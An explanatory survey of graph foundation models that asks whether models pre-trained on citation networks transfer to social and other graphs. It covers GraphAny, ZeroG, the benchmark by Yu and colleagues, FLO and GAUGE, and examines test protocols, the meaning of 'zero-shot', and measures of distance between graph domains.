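Many graphs have no text. Eremeev and colleagues mention transport, biological and transaction networks, whose nodes often have numerical or categorical features. A researcher can write an account's balance as a sentence and encode that, but Eremeev and colleagues argue that this makes poor use of numbers. A language model can also solve much of the task without the graph, so researchers need to check separately how much the graph model contributed to a good score.

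### Using structure alone

Features that depend only on the links can be computed for every graph, including a social network with no user data. Eremeev and colleagues compute each node's degree, its PageRank and its position according to the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the links. They also use PEARL, which assigns random numbers to the nodes, runs a GNN on them and averages the outputs over many repetitions. The random numbers help the GNN distinguish nodes that would otherwise look identical. Eremeev and colleagues found the averaged outputs useful even when the GNN was untrained.

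Degree is defined the same way in every graph, but the same degree can mean different things. In the ZeroGAR datasets, the average node has about four links in Cora and 13 in Instagram, so a node with eight links is above average in Cora but below average in Instagram. A model that uses only structure also discards any information that the words or user profiles contain about the label.

Random walks are another way to represent structure. *Toward a Graph Foundation Model* (Tang and Chen, 2025) represents a node by several walks that start from it, and marks every node on a walk with its shortest-path distance from the start. Tang and Chen prove that sufficiently many walks of sufficient length, together with these distances, are enough to reconstruct the node's whole neighbourhood. Walks can sometimes allow transfer using structure alone, but this model does not do so, because each node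 on a walk also has features from a language model. For graphs without text, they suggest describing the structure in words, such as "a node with medium degree and high betweenness centrality", and encoding the description.

### GraphAny: fitting the classifier on the target

The methods so far change the features so that the source model can accept them. *Fully-inductive Node Classification on Arbitrary Graphs* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduced GraphAny, which leaves the features unchanged and fits new classifiers on each target graph. The only thing it carries over from the source is a rule for combining those classifiers' predictions.

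The basic component is a LinearGNN. It first averages features over neighbours, or leaves them as they are, which gives a table $F$. If $F_L$ contains the rows for the labelled target nodes and $Y_L$ their labels, the weights with the smallest squared error on those nodes are

$$W^{*} = F_L^{+}\,Y_L$$

where $F_L^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $F_L$, a generalisation of the matrix inverse to tables that are not square. The predictions for all nodes are then $\hat{Y} = F\,W^{*}$. In LastFM Asia, 360 users have labels, so $F_L$ is 360 × 128 and $Y_L$ is 360 × 18. The result, $W^{*}$, is a 128 × 18 matrix, which is exactly the shape that the target needs. It takes one calculation and no gradual training, and no number in it comes from Cora.

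GraphAny uses five LinearGNNs. With $\bar{A}$ as the matrix that averages over neighbours, their inputs are

$$X,\quad \bar{A}X,\quad \bar{A}^2X,\quad (I-\bar{A})X,\quad (I-\bar{A})^2X$$

The first of the five predictions ignores the links, the next two average over one and two steps along them, and the last two measure how a node differs from its surroundings. A small neural network then sets the weight of each prediction for each node. Only this network learns from the source.

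The small network must not depend on the order or number of features and classes if it is to work on any target, so its inputs are the distances between the five predictions. If one LinearGNN gives a node the scores (0.9, 0.1) and another gives it (0.2, 0.8), the squared distance between them is 0.98, and swapping the two classes doesn't change it. Five predictions give 20 such inputs, one for each ordered pair, whether the graph has two classes or 70. Distances tend to shrink as the number of classes grows, so GraphAny rescales them separately for each node to keep them in a similar range across graphs.

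During training on Cora, GraphAny repeatedly draws two separate groups of labelled papers. It fits the LinearGNNs on one group and uses the other to adjust the small network. Zhao and colleagues switched off the two LinearGNNs based on differences during training in their experiments, because the model gave them little weight anyway. GraphAny therefore transfers roughly a rule from Cora to a social network for when to rely on a node's own features and when to rely on its neighbours.

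The next table compares GraphAny trained on Cora with a GCN trained separately on each target. The Reddit graph here links posts, not users.

| Target | Features | Classes | Labelled target nodes | GraphAny from Cora | GCN trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM Asia | 128 | 18 | 360 | 80.8 | 81.9 |
| BlogCatalog | 8,189 | 6 | 120 | 72.5 | 71.5 |
| Deezer | 128 | 2 | 40 | 52.0 | 53.7 |
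| Reddit | 602 | 41 | 153,431 | 90.5 | 94.9 |

GraphAny comes within about two points of the GCN on three of the four graphs, although both are close to chance on Deezer, another network of music listeners. These scores are evidence that the combining rule works outside citation networks, but much weaker evidence that the model learned about social networks from Cora, since the target labels determine every LinearGNN. On Reddit, GraphAny uses over a thousand times as many labelled target nodes as the 140 labelled nodes it had in Cora. Across all 31 graphs in the study, the Cora-trained model averaged 67.0%, compared with 64.4% for the best single LinearGNN, which uses no source graph.

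### Predicting labels that the source never had

GraphAny gets its new output layer from labelled target nodes. Eremeev and colleagues also use labelled target nodes, but they turn each node into a table row containing its own features, summaries of its neighbours' features and the structural features described above. They give the table to a tabular foundation model, which uses labelled rows as context to predict the labels of other rows without changing its weights. One of the models they use, TabPFNv2, was trained on synthetic tables and accepts at most ten classes. A model used this way can do well on a social network without having been trained on a citation network or any other source graph.

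With only a few labels, a common choice is to represent each class by a prototype, the average of its labelled examples. If $S_c$ is the set of *K* labelled nodes in class *c* and $z_i$ is the representation of node *i*, the prototype is

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in S_c} z_i$$

and the model assigns every other node to the class with the most similar prototype. This works for any number of classes. With *K* = 1, each prototype is just one node, so an unusual example can spoil the predictions for a whole class.

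A researcher can also train a new output layer on the target graph while keeping the rest of the model fixed. Tong and colleagues use logistic regression for this, and Tang and Chen use a small neural network. The new layer can partly make up for badly aligned inputs because it learns what each part of the representation means in the target graph.

Using the text of class labels lets a model classify nodes in a target graph without any labelled nodes from that graph. ZeroG encodes class descriptions and node texts with the same language model, so each class and each node becomes a vector of 768 numbers. It averages each node's vector with those of its neighbours several times, then predicts the class whose vector has the largest dot product with the node's. Training on labelled source graphs raises the score of each node's correct class description relative to the others. ZeroG adjusts only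 about 70,000 parameters of the language model because updating all of them led to severe overfitting, with accuracy on Cora falling from 69% to 17%.

Other methods get an answer directly from a large language model. In *CHARM* (2026), which transfers between graphs of products, the language model evaluates every category name as a possible answer. In *Agentic Graph Token Reasoning*, Peng and Yang (2026) use a GNN to compress part of a graph into a few vectors that the language model takes as input. The language model can request several such parts before it answers. Peng and Yang note that language models tend to ignore these vectors when they are also given text, and they designed the training to counteract this.

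### Test protocols and the target data they use

The source can be one graph, several graphs of one kind, or a mixture. GraphAny's Cora test uses one source graph. Tong and colleagues use six graphs and hold out each in turn, training on the other five. As in *SAMGPT*, each dataset counts as a domain, so when Cora is the "unseen domain", the sources still include two other citation networks, Citeseer and Pubmed. Yu and colleagues use a stricter test, in which models train on three citation networks (Cora, ACM and DBLP) and then adapt to other kinds of graph, including Wikipedia, Actor and Chameleon from their social and web group.

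In both studies, pre-training uses no source labels, and the encoder, which turns nodes into representations, stays frozen during adaptation. Only a small added component learns from the target. Fine-tuning also updates the encoder, which can raise the score but makes it harder to tell how much of the score came from the source, since the target labels can change everything the model learned there.

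The number of labels varies even among tests with a frozen encoder. In their main test, Tong and colleagues train the output layer on 10% of the target's nodes and validate on another 10%, which is about 270 papers each for Cora. Yu and colleagues set aside 20% of the target as a pool, draw one or five labelled nodes per class from it, and test on the other 80%. Chameleon has five classes, so they draw five or 25 labelled nodes.

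Because the choice of those few nodes matters so much, Yu and colleagues draw 50 different sets, called episodes, and run each with five random seeds, for 250 runs per dataset. On Wikipedia, a GCN trained directly on one example per class averaged 48% accuracy with a standard deviation of 39 points, so a single draw could have given almost any result.

| Test | Source | Labelled target nodes | Part fitted to the target |
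|---|---|---|---|
| GraphAny on LastFM Asia | Cora, with labels | 360 | five linear classifiers |
| Tong and colleagues on Cora | five other graphs, without labels | about 540, half for validation | SVD projection and output layer |
| Yu and colleagues on Chameleon | Cora, ACM and DBLP, without labels | 5 or 25 | small adapter |
| ZeroGAR on Instagram | arXiv and Amazon products | none | none, but the model receives class descriptions |

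All four tests also give the model the target's links and node features. A result from the second row therefore cannot be compared with one from the third, even if both papers call their encoder frozen and their target unseen.

### The dispute over "zero-shot"

Some papers describe tests as "zero-shot" even though they use labelled target nodes. One technique adds an artificial node for each target class and links it to the real nodes known to belong to that class. The model then classifies a test node by predicting which artificial node it should link to. The model's weights do not change, but building the links requires labels, so Eremeev and colleagues argue that the technique should be called in-context learning. They add that two of the papers compare such scores with other methods' one-shot and five-shot results without clearly stating how many labelled nodes their own method received.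 Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by calling GraphAny "fully-inductive" rather than zero-shot.

In *Billion-Scale Graph Foundation Models*, Bechler-Speicher, Gottlieb and colleagues at Meta (2026) argue that zero-shot prediction for nodes is not well defined when a node's representation has a different length from the list of classes, because the model has to learn a projection from one to the other. They therefore report zero-shot scores only for link prediction. Two nodes are either linked or not in every graph, so the output layer from pre-training still applies.

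They also cite Eremeev and colleagues for the claim that existing tests use labels from the pre-training graph, but Eremeev and colleagues objected to the use of labels from the target graph. A zero-shot test can use labels from a separate source graph with different classes, which ZeroG relies on, but not labels from the target.

Methods that use label text have a good reply to the argument about projections. Suppose $Z$ holds a 768-number representation of each Instagram user, and $C$ holds the encoded descriptions of the two classes. Then

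$$\underbrace{Z}_{11339\,\times\,768}\;\underbrace{C^{\top}}_{768\,\times\,2}$$

gives two scores per user. The projection is $C^{\top}$, and it comes from the class descriptions without any labelled user. This is also how zero-shot learning works elsewhere. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that has never seen a picture of a zebra but can recognise one from its knowledge of stripes and horse-like animals. ZeroGAR's definition is suitably strict: no labelled target nodes, no updates for the target task, and no overlap between source and target classes.

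The reply only covers graphs with meaningful class names and, in most cases, text on the nodes. Yu and colleagues could not run G2P2 and GraphCLIP on Chameleon because both methods need label text and Chameleon's labels have none. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues are largely right about graphs like that, because a classifier needs some source for the meaning of the classes, and labelled nodes are the obvious one.

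Some methods are harder to classify. In *When Links Mislead* (2026), a language model predicts labels for a sample of target nodes from their texts. The sample has 20 times as many nodes as there are classes. The average of the nodes with the same predicted label becomes the prototype for that class. The test uses no true labels, so it meets the usual definition, but the classifier still learns from examples with predicted labels. These labels are also unreliable, since a language model's labels were right for only about 60% of nodes across the paper's eleven graphs when used directly as predictions.

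Even in a "zero-shot" test, the language model may already have encountered the target data. Li and colleagues warn that large language models may have memorised parts of common test datasets during training. This is a particular risk with citation networks, because their papers are widely available online.

### Two tests of citation-to-social transfer

A survey could class both GraphAny's test on LastFM Asia and ZeroGAR's test on Instagram as transfer from citation networks to social networks, but the tasks differ. GraphAny determines how to combine five classifiers fitted to 360 labelled users. ZeroGAR has no labelled users and predicts whether an account is commercial from a short profile, a list of follow relationships and two class descriptions.

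A model that does well on one of these tasks may be unable to run on the other. GraphAny cannot run on Instagram without labelled users, even if the profile texts are good. ZeroG needs text, so it cannot use the 128 numbers that describe a LastFM user. GraphAny's 81% on LastFM Asia and ZeroG's 57% on Instagram therefore don't show that GraphAny transfers better. LastFM Asia also has 18 classes and Instagram has two, so the same accuracy would mean something different in each test.

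The models in ZeroGAR train on Amazon products as well as arXiv papers, so its result isn't purely citation-to-social transfer either. GraphCLIP had the highest Instagram score of the 13 models in ZeroGAR, at 65%. The original version, described in *GraphCLIP* (2024), was also pre-trained on a Reddit graph in which users are linked if they have replied to each other, so an Instagram score from that version would partly measure transfer from one social network to another.

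## What happens when models trained on citation networks are tested on social networks?

Researchers can adapt models pre-trained on citation networks to social networks, but the results so far are modest. In the broadest test, with one labelled example per class, the best model classified 29% of film actors correctly, compared with 20% for random guessing. Models pre-trained on products, molecules, proteins and Bitcoin transactions did about as well on most of the same targets, so little of the score seems to come from anything specific to citation networks.

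This test is part of the benchmark that Yu and colleagues published in March 2026. The benchmark covers eight graph foundation models and 33 datasets across seven topic domains and six format domains.

### What the "social" graphs contain

Eight of the datasets form a domain called "social and web", but they have little in common.

| Graph | Nodes | An edge means | Label to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
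| Reddit | users and posts | the user interacted with the post | whether the user is banned |
| Wikipedia | users and pages | the user edited the page | whether the user is banned |
| Actor | actors | both names appear on one Wikipedia page | one of five categories, such as "English actors" |
| Chameleon | Wikipedia pages about chameleons | a hyperlink | one of five levels of daily traffic |
| Texas, Wisconsin, Cornell | web pages of a computer science department | a hyperlink | student, project, course, staff or faculty |
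| IMDB | films, actors, directors, keywords | for example, "directed by" | the film's genre |

Unlike the Facebook-100 networks, none of these graphs represents friendships. The benchmark's closest match to a network of people is DGraph, which Yu and colleagues classify as a finance dataset. Its nodes are 3.7 million users of a financial company, and its 11 edge types include emergency contacts.

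The meaning of an edge affects what message passing does. In Cora, averaging over neighbours mixes a paper with other papers, which usually have the same subject. In the Wikipedia graph, all of a user's neighbours are pages, which can't be banned. A user receives information about other users only after a second step, from people who edited the same pages. Homophily in the usual sense does not apply, and the benchmark lists no homophily value for this graph.

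Dataset names can also be ambiguous. A claim that a model "transfers to Reddit" could refer to any of three graphs. The one in GraphAny's tests links posts to posts, the one in GraphCLIP's original pre-training links users who replied to each other, and the one here links users to posts.

The label "citation network" is almost as imprecise. Only one of the benchmark's three citation sources, Cora, consists purely of papers linked by citations. ACM also has nodes for authors, subjects and terms. DBLP's listed edges connect papers to their authors, terms and venues, not to the papers they cite, and its usual task is to predict an author's research area.

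### Four ways to choose the training graphs

Yu and colleagues pre-train the same eight models on different collections of graphs.

| Setting | Pre-training graphs | Test graphs |
|---|---|---|
| I: all topics, unseen targets | 20 graphs from all seven topics | the 13 other graphs |
| II: all topics, seen targets | the same 20 graphs | graphs from among the 20 |
| III: citation only | Cora, ACM and DBLP | the same 13 graphs as in Setting I |
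| IV: one basic format | Photo, Computers, COX2, PROTEINS, ENZYMES and Elliptic | nine of the 13 graphs |

Graphs in Setting IV's basic format have one type of node and one type of edge, no text, no changes over time, and high homophily where it applies. The six graphs in this setting cover Amazon products, molecules, proteins and Bitcoin transactions. None is a citation or social network, so Setting IV is a useful comparison for Setting III.

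Only Setting III tests transfer from citation networks to social networks. Five of the 20 graphs in Setting I, including Reddit, are from the social and web domain, so a good score on Wikipedia could come from training on another graph of users and their activity. In Setting II, the model has already trained on the target's unlabelled nodes and edges. Even then, the best foundation model reached only 55.7% on Reddit with one label per class, with a standard deviation of 30 points.

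The eight models handle differences between graphs in several ways. GCOPE adds an artificial node for each source graph and connects these nodes to each other. MDGPT learns a small set of adjustment values, called a token, for each graph's features, and SAMGPT also learns tokens that adjust message passing. MDGFM rebuilds each graph's links to make the graphs' structures more alike. GFT learns a vocabulary of tree-shaped patterns of neighbours. G2P2 and GraphCLIP learn to match parts of a graph to text, and UniGraph2 combines text with other kinds of data.

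Before pre-training, the benchmark code turns every graph into a common form. It flattens typed graphs such as ACM and DBLP for models designed for a single type of node. For models that can't handle time, it merges all edits in the Wikipedia graph into one static network and gives each user the label from their last recorded edit. This may lose the order of a user's edits, which could matter for predicting a ban.

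### Scores after training on citations only

The table gives accuracy in Setting III with one labelled target node per class. Pubmed is a citation network that the models had not seen, and the other three are from the social and web domain. A dash means the model could not run on that graph.

| Model | Pubmed | Wikipedia | Actor | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCOPE | 37.9 ± 5.5 | 52.8 ± 27.8 | 23.2 ± 7.7 | 21.8 ± 3.4 |
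| MDGPT | 47.9 ± 10.3 | 51.8 ± 29.1 | 27.8 ± 10.7 | 27.3 ± 5.0 |
| MDGFM | 35.6 ± 6.6 | 50.7 ± 28.5 | 18.2 ± 5.8 | 23.2 ± 3.6 |
| SAMGPT | 48.1 ± 6.8 | 59.2 ± 30.3 | 25.8 ± 7.3 | 28.1 ± 4.8 |
| G2P2 | 43.3 ± 8.6 | 44.3 ± 7.8 | 28.9 ± 9.7 | – |
| GraphCLIP | 35.6 ± 4.0 | 43.0 ± 24.2 | 23.6 ± 5.6 | – |
| GFT | 44.8 ± 8.0 | 58.0 ± 26.0 | 27.8 ± 7.6 | 25.8 ± 4.8 |
| UniGraph2 | 50.1 ± 9.4 | 48.8 ± 21.2 | 28.0 ± 8.3 | 25.6 ± 4.5 |

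Random guessing scores 33% on Pubmed, which has three classes, and 20% on Actor and Chameleon. The average model beats guessing by about ten points on Pubmed and by about five on the other two. MDGFM does worse than guessing on Actor. A GCN trained from scratch on the same few labels reaches about 27% on both Actor and Chameleon, and the best pre-trained models do only slightly better.

The Wikipedia scores are much higher but hard to interpret. If bans are rare, a model that labels nearly everyone "not banned" gets a high accuracy, and one that labels nearly everyone "banned" gets a very low one. Swings between these extremes, depending on which users have labels, would explain a standard deviation of 30 points. Macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes so that a rare class counts as much as a common one, is much lower. GFT has the highest macro-F1, at 38.

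GraphCLIP is at a disadvantage on graphs like this one because it discards a node's original features and encodes the node's text instead. In the benchmark's version of Reddit, that text is only the word "user" or "post". Wikipedia has the same format, so GraphCLIP may have had almost nothing to distinguish one user from another.

The standard deviations describe the spread of single runs. The average over 50 draws of labelled nodes has a smaller standard error, roughly the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{50}$, which is about 4 points for SAMGPT on Wikipedia and 0.7 on Chameleon. SAMGPT's one-point lead over GFT on Wikipedia is too small to distinguish from chance, but its six-point lead over GCOPE on Chameleon is probably real.

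Increasing the number of target labels from one to five per class raises the best score among citation-trained models by about ten points on two of the three social and web graphs, to 38.9% on Actor and 37.8% on Chameleon. This gain is larger than the best model's lead over guessing with one label per class. On Wikipedia, the best score rises by only one point, to 60.3%.

The same citation-trained models were also tested on the benchmark's other domains. The table gives the best one-shot result for each domain, which slightly overstates their performance because nobody would know in advance which model to pick.

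| Domain | Target | Prediction | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | ogbn-mag | a paper's venue, out of 349 | SAMGPT, 6.6 ± 0.7 |
| E-commerce | Products | a product's category, out of 47 | SAMGPT, 24.3 ± 4.4 |
| Finance | T-Finance | normal or fraudulent account | UniGraph2, 60.8 ± 21.0 |
| Finance | DGraph, users | normal user or fraudster | MDGFM, 42.0 ± 28.0 |
| Finance | DGraph, edges | a relation's type, out of 11 | SAMGPT, 10.8 ± 3.1 |
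| Proteins | ogbn-proteins | a protein's functions | GFT, 56.0 ± 11.6 |
| Molecules | PCBA | biological activity | MDGPT, 62.5 ± 24.4 |
| Molecules | BZR | active or inactive | SAMGPT, 59.3 ± 15.5 |
| Common sense | Wiki | relation between two entities | SAMGPT, 11.6 ± 3.0 |
| Common sense | WN18RR | relation between two words | GraphCLIP, 16.1 ± 5.6 |

These accuracies are not directly comparable because the number of classes varies widely. Rescaling them so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100 roughly corrects for this. Pubmed then gets 25, Products 23, Actor 11, Chameleon 10 and ogbn-mag 6. Products, a shopping graph, scores almost as high as Pubmed, an unseen citation network, while ogbn-mag, the other citation network, scores lower than both web-based graphs, Actor and Chameleon. On DGraph's edges, which connect people, the best accuracy is 10.8%, barely above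 the 9.1% expected from guessing.

### Does it matter what the models trained on?

Yu and colleagues suggest that citation graphs might have more in common with social graphs than with molecules, since people create both citation and social graphs. If so, pre-training on a wide mixture of topics should help most on targets that are far from citation graphs, such as molecules.

To check this, they compared each model's scores after pre-training on citation networks alone and after pre-training on all topics. The wider mixture helped in at least half of the model-dataset pairs in five of the seven domains. But the benefit did not track how similar the pre-training and test topics were. On molecules, citation-only pre-training was often as good or slightly better, even though the mixture contained two molecule datasets. They conclude that differences between individual datasets matter more than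 topic.

The five-out-of-seven result is weaker evidence for variety than it sounds. If the two kinds of pre-training were equally good and each domain's result were a coin toss, the mixture would do better in five or more domains 23% of the time. The mixture also differs in more than its number of topics, with 20 graphs instead of three, more formats, and the much larger arXiv network as a fourth citation source. The addition of arXiv may explain why six of the eight models did better on Pubmed with the mixture.

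Results differed across the three social and web targets. Pre-training on the mixture gave higher one-shot accuracy than citation-only pre-training for six of eight models on Actor and five of six on Chameleon, but for only one of eight on Wikipedia. Yet Wikipedia is the target most similar to a dataset in the mixture, Reddit, which also links users to things they interacted with and has the same label. With five labels per class, citation-only pre-training was still better for six of the eight models on Wikipedia.

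One possible explanation is interference, since Wikipedia changes over time and Yu and colleagues find that mixing formats tends to hurt on such graphs. Another is that DBLP is a good match for Wikipedia, because an author who writes papers has much the same position in the network as a user who edits pages. The benchmark does not test either explanation, and some of the pattern may be chance because the spreads on Wikipedia are so large.

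Setting IV tests more directly whether citations matter at all. The next table shows one-shot accuracy averaged over the eight models (six on Chameleon).

| Pre-training graphs | Pubmed | Wikipedia | Actor | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three citation graphs | 42.9 | 51.1 | 25.4 | 25.3 |
| Six graphs of products, molecules, proteins and Bitcoin | 42.4 | 53.7 | 23.7 | 25.4 |
| Twenty graphs of all topics | 45.0 | 46.9 | 26.4 | 26.3 |

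Training the models on products, molecules, proteins and Bitcoin transactions instead of citation graphs changes their average score by 0.1 points on Chameleon and by less than three on Wikipedia and Actor. Even on Pubmed, which is itself a citation network, the average changes by only 0.5 points. Individual models vary more, and UniGraph2 loses 5.5 points on Actor. But on average, training on citation networks does not seem to help these models on social networks much more than training on the other data does.

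Either the models learn something general about graphs that they could learn from almost any source, or they learn little that is useful on the target and most of the score comes from the target's own features and labels. Both explanations predict the same table, and only a comparison with models that had no source training can distinguish them.

### Adding one source graph at a time

In October 2026, Tong and colleagues used a more gradual design to study the value of extra source graphs. They started with one and added others in a fixed order until there were five, keeping the amount of training constant. Their six graphs are three citation networks, a co-authorship network and two Amazon product networks, so none of the sources or targets is a social network.

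Training on five source graphs instead of one changed the accuracy of four earlier methods by at most 0.63 points on any target. FLO gained between 1.37 and 6.31 points. The paper that introduced FLO attributes the earlier methods' lack of improvement to two features. First, message passing makes neighbouring nodes look alike. Second, these methods start with random alignment parameters and update them on each source graph in turn, so the updates from different graphs conflict.

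FLO tries to fix the blurring by training two networks side by side. One is a GCN. The other sees only each node's own features and no links. Both learn to reconstruct features that the training procedure has partly hidden. They also learn from each other which nodes are similar. For a node *i* and a set of candidate nodes $C_i$, each network computes

$$p(c \mid i) = \frac{\exp(\cos(z_i, z_c)/\tau)}{\sum_{c' \in C_i}\exp(\cos(z_i, z_{c'})/\tau)}$$

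where $z$ is a node's representation, cos measures how closely two representations point in the same direction, and $\tau$ is 0.2. A candidate with a cosine of 0.8 gets about 2.7 times the weight of one with 0.6. The candidates are the node itself, nodes reached by short random walks and nodes drawn at random. Each network is trained to match the other's weights, which pushes the GCN to preserve similarities that are visible in the features alone.

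To reduce how much the source graphs pull training in different directions, FLO has each of its two networks learn from a slowly updated copy of the other. After each training step, the copy's parameters are set to a weighted average of their old values (99%) and the network's current values (1%). In an idealised calculation with five source graphs, this averaging shrinks the back-and-forth movement between graphs to less than 1% of its original size. During the first 40 rounds of training, FLO's loss never rose by more than 6.6% from one round to the next, while SAMGPT's rose by as much as 371%.

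Tong and colleagues found that removing the exchange between the two networks lowered accuracy by 6.0 points on Citeseer and 2.6 on Cora, but by less than half a point on the other four target graphs. Letting the second network also use the links produced no gain on any target.

FLO improves more steeply as sources are added partly because it starts lower. With five sources, it leads MDGPT, SAMGPT and MDGFM by at most 4.3 points on any target. If those results match the runs that varied the number of sources, FLO must have been behind all three with a single source on the graph where it gained 6.31 points. The sources were also added in a fixed order, so the effect of their number can't be separated from the effect of particular sources.

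The results conflict with the benchmark less than they first appear to. In the main test, Tong and colleagues fit the final classifier to 10% of the target's nodes, so the choice of sources may matter less than it does with one label per class. They also ran one-shot tests, in which FLO averaged 59.2% and the best competing method 55.5%. But in those tests they chose FLO's number of feature dimensions and number of extra averaging steps separately for each target, which makes its lead harder to attribute to pre-training.

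### Leaving the domain with text and source labels

Some of the earlier evidence on far transfer comes from ZeroG, a 2024 method that matches node texts to class descriptions. Li and colleagues trained it on graphs of either the same kind as the target or a different kind, and never used target labels. The co-purchase graphs used for training were P-Home and P-Tech, which cover two sets of Amazon products.

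| Target | Same-domain sources | Other-domain sources | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 68.7 | 67.7 | −1.1 |
| Pubmed | 78.0 | 69.1 | −8.9 |
| Citeseer | 64.9 | 53.2 | −11.8 |
| P-Home | 73.2 | 71.5 | −1.8 |
| P-Tech | 83.0 | 83.2 | +0.2 |

The change of domain is the same for all three citation networks, from citations to products, but the drop in performance ranges from about 1 point to 12. Someone who tested only on Cora would conclude that changing domains barely affects performance. Li and colleagues suggest that Citeseer and Pubmed depend more on domain-specific knowledge, but they do not test this or report the spread over repeated runs.

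On Wiki-CS, a network of hyperlinked Wikipedia articles, ZeroG scored 61.0% after training on product graphs and 53.3% after training on four citation networks. Wiki-CS is closer in structure to the product graphs, although its topic, computer science, is closer to those of the citation networks. Its nodes average 37 links, compared with 27 and 88 in the two product graphs and between 3 and 14 in the citation networks.

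OFA, an earlier foundation model, showed the opposite pattern on Wiki-CS, scoring 48.4% with citation sources and 21.1% with product sources. Structure therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the better source depends on the model as well as the graphs.

Wiki-CS is a web graph without people in it, so none of these tests involves a social network. Both models also had labels for their source graphs and text on every node, so their results do not carry over to the eight models in the benchmark by Yu and colleagues, which were pre-trained without labels and in some cases without text.

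### From papers to knowledge graphs and molecules

Other studies have tested models on targets that differ from citation networks even more than social networks do. Tang and Chen pre-trained one copy of their random-walk model on arXiv papers, one on the knowledge graph FB15K237, and one on ChEMBL, a collection of molecules. They then froze each copy and trained a small classifier on each target.

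| Pre-training data | Cora | WikiCS | WN18RR | FB15K237 | HIV | PCBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 76.6 | 80.0 | 94.6 | 94.1 | 73.5 | 79.7 |
| Knowledge graph | 73.7 | 79.5 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 73.6 | 79.0 |
| Molecules | 70.3 | 79.3 | 94.0 | 93.5 | 74.9 | 80.6 |
| Ten datasets | 79.3 | 80.3 | 95.3 | 95.2 | 75.2 | 81.0 |

The arXiv model scores within one point of the knowledge-graph model on both knowledge graphs, and within 1.4 points of the molecule model on both sets of molecules. On WikiCS, the arXiv and molecule models differ by only 0.7 points. The exception is Cora, which consists of computer science papers, as arXiv does, and where the arXiv model leads by 6.3 points.

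Tang and Chen interpret the small gaps as a sign of strong transfer between domains. They may be right, but every node in these graphs also has features from Llama 2, a language model that already encodes much information about papers, words and chemicals. If performance comes mostly from those features and the newly trained classifier, the pre-training data will make little difference whether or not anything transfers. The gap on Cora suggests that pre-training contributes something, at least when the source is close to the target.

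Tests on proteins gave similar results without a language model. Tong and colleagues pre-trained eight methods on their six graphs of papers, authors and products, then trained a classifier on 20% of the graphs in two protein datasets. On PROTEINS, all eight methods scored between 70.7% and 72.5%, with standard deviations of two or three points. On ENZYMES, they scored between 29.6% and 35.9%, above the 17% expected from guessing among six classes. FLO, which led most of the other tests, came second or third. Tong and colleagues suggest that it had too few features to work with, only 21 and 32 per node.

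In the benchmark by Yu and colleagues, including protein graphs in the pre-training data gave no clear advantage on ogbn-proteins. Of the six models that could run, four had higher one-shot accuracy after training on citation graphs alone, but four had higher macro-F1 after training on the mixture that included protein graphs. Those protein graphs came from PROTEINS and ENZYMES, where each node is a segment of a single protein, whereas each node in ogbn-proteins is a whole protein. A shared label such as "protein" or "social" is therefore weak evidence that two graphs are similar.

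### Common shapes with different meanings

Text-free methods often assume that small patterns such as triangles carry knowledge from one graph to another. But Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Common Substructures Transferable?* that a pattern's meaning depends on its surroundings, as a word's does. For example, three papers that cite each other probably share a subject, while three people who list each other as emergency contacts may be a family, which does little to predict whether one of them commits fraud.

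Their method, GAUGE, looks for patterns whose role stays the same in different surroundings. It gives each node *i* its own local coordinate system, stored in a matrix $Q_i$, and translates between two linked nodes with

$$P_{ij} = Q_i^{\top} Q_j$$

If a vector returns unchanged after being translated around a triangle of nodes, the local coordinate systems are consistent. Sun and colleagues call such a region flat and treat flatness as a sign that a pattern can transfer. During pre-training, GAUGE learns to align compatible neighbours. On a new graph, it freezes the pre-trained part and fits only two linear layers, one for the new features and one for the new task.

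The training loss also serves as an estimate of how much effort a transfer will take, which would be useful for choosing a source graph. But flatness is an incomplete guide to transfer, because a region without triangles counts as flat whatever its nodes represent. The Wikipedia graph of users and pages has no triangles, since users link only to pages and pages only to users. It therefore counts as perfectly flat, but that doesn't show whether a model trained on citations can predict which users will be banned.

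## Can the distance between two graph domains be measured, and does it predict transfer?

Researchers have several ways to measure how different two graphs are, but no measure so far reliably predicts whether a model will transfer between graphs of different kinds. The most encouraging test covered seven gene networks, which are all the same kind of graph. In other tests, the measured distance fell while the error rose, or one model improved and another got worse at the same distance.

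A distance measure that predicted transfer would save a lot of work. Someone with an unlabelled social network could compare it with a dozen possible source graphs and pre-train on the closest one, instead of pre-training on all twelve and then labelling users to find out which source worked.

### Near and far in detection

Some working definitions of distance don't need a formula. UB-GOLD, the 2024 benchmark from *Unifying Unsupervised Graph-Level Anomaly Detection and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tests detectors on whole graphs. It mainly defines a near graph as one from the same dataset as the training graphs but from a class not included in training, and a far graph as one from another dataset. For a detector trained on one class of AIDS, a dataset of molecules screened for activity against HIV, molecules of the other class are near, and molecules from DHFR, a dataset of enzyme inhibitors,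 are far. UB-GOLD also defines distance by size within ZINC, another dataset of molecules, where unseen smaller graphs are near and unseen larger ones are far.

These definitions differ from the ones used for transfer. AIDS and DHFR both consist of molecules, so moving a model from one to the other is a near shift, but UB-GOLD counts DHFR as far.

Near graphs are usually harder to detect than far ones, but how much harder varies widely. The table gives the ROC-AUC of four detectors on near graphs and then on far ones.

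| Detector | AIDS | BZR (molecules) | ENZYMES (proteins) | ZINC, by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD-D | 87.8 → 99.0 | 87.5 → 99.3 | 58.1 → 71.6 | 55.9 → 67.7 |
| SIGNET | 97.2 → 98.0 | 88.9 → 95.5 | 71.6 → 67.5 | 72.9 → 80.5 |
| OCGTL | 99.6 → 100.0 | 65.2 → 84.6 | 74.2 → 80.1 | 84.4 → 99.6 |
| GLADC | 98.7 → 100.0 | 64.4 → 79.6 | 41.3 → 43.0 | 11.6 → 35.6 |

Ten of the detectors learn the representation and the anomaly score together. They did better on far graphs than on near ones in 39 of 40 comparisons, all except SIGNET on ENZYMES. Four others compute a representation first and then run a separate outlier detector on it. They stayed close to chance and did slightly better on near graphs in 11 of 16 comparisons. The individual scores are imprecise because each group of test graphs had only 17 molecules for BZR and 20 proteins for ENZYMES.

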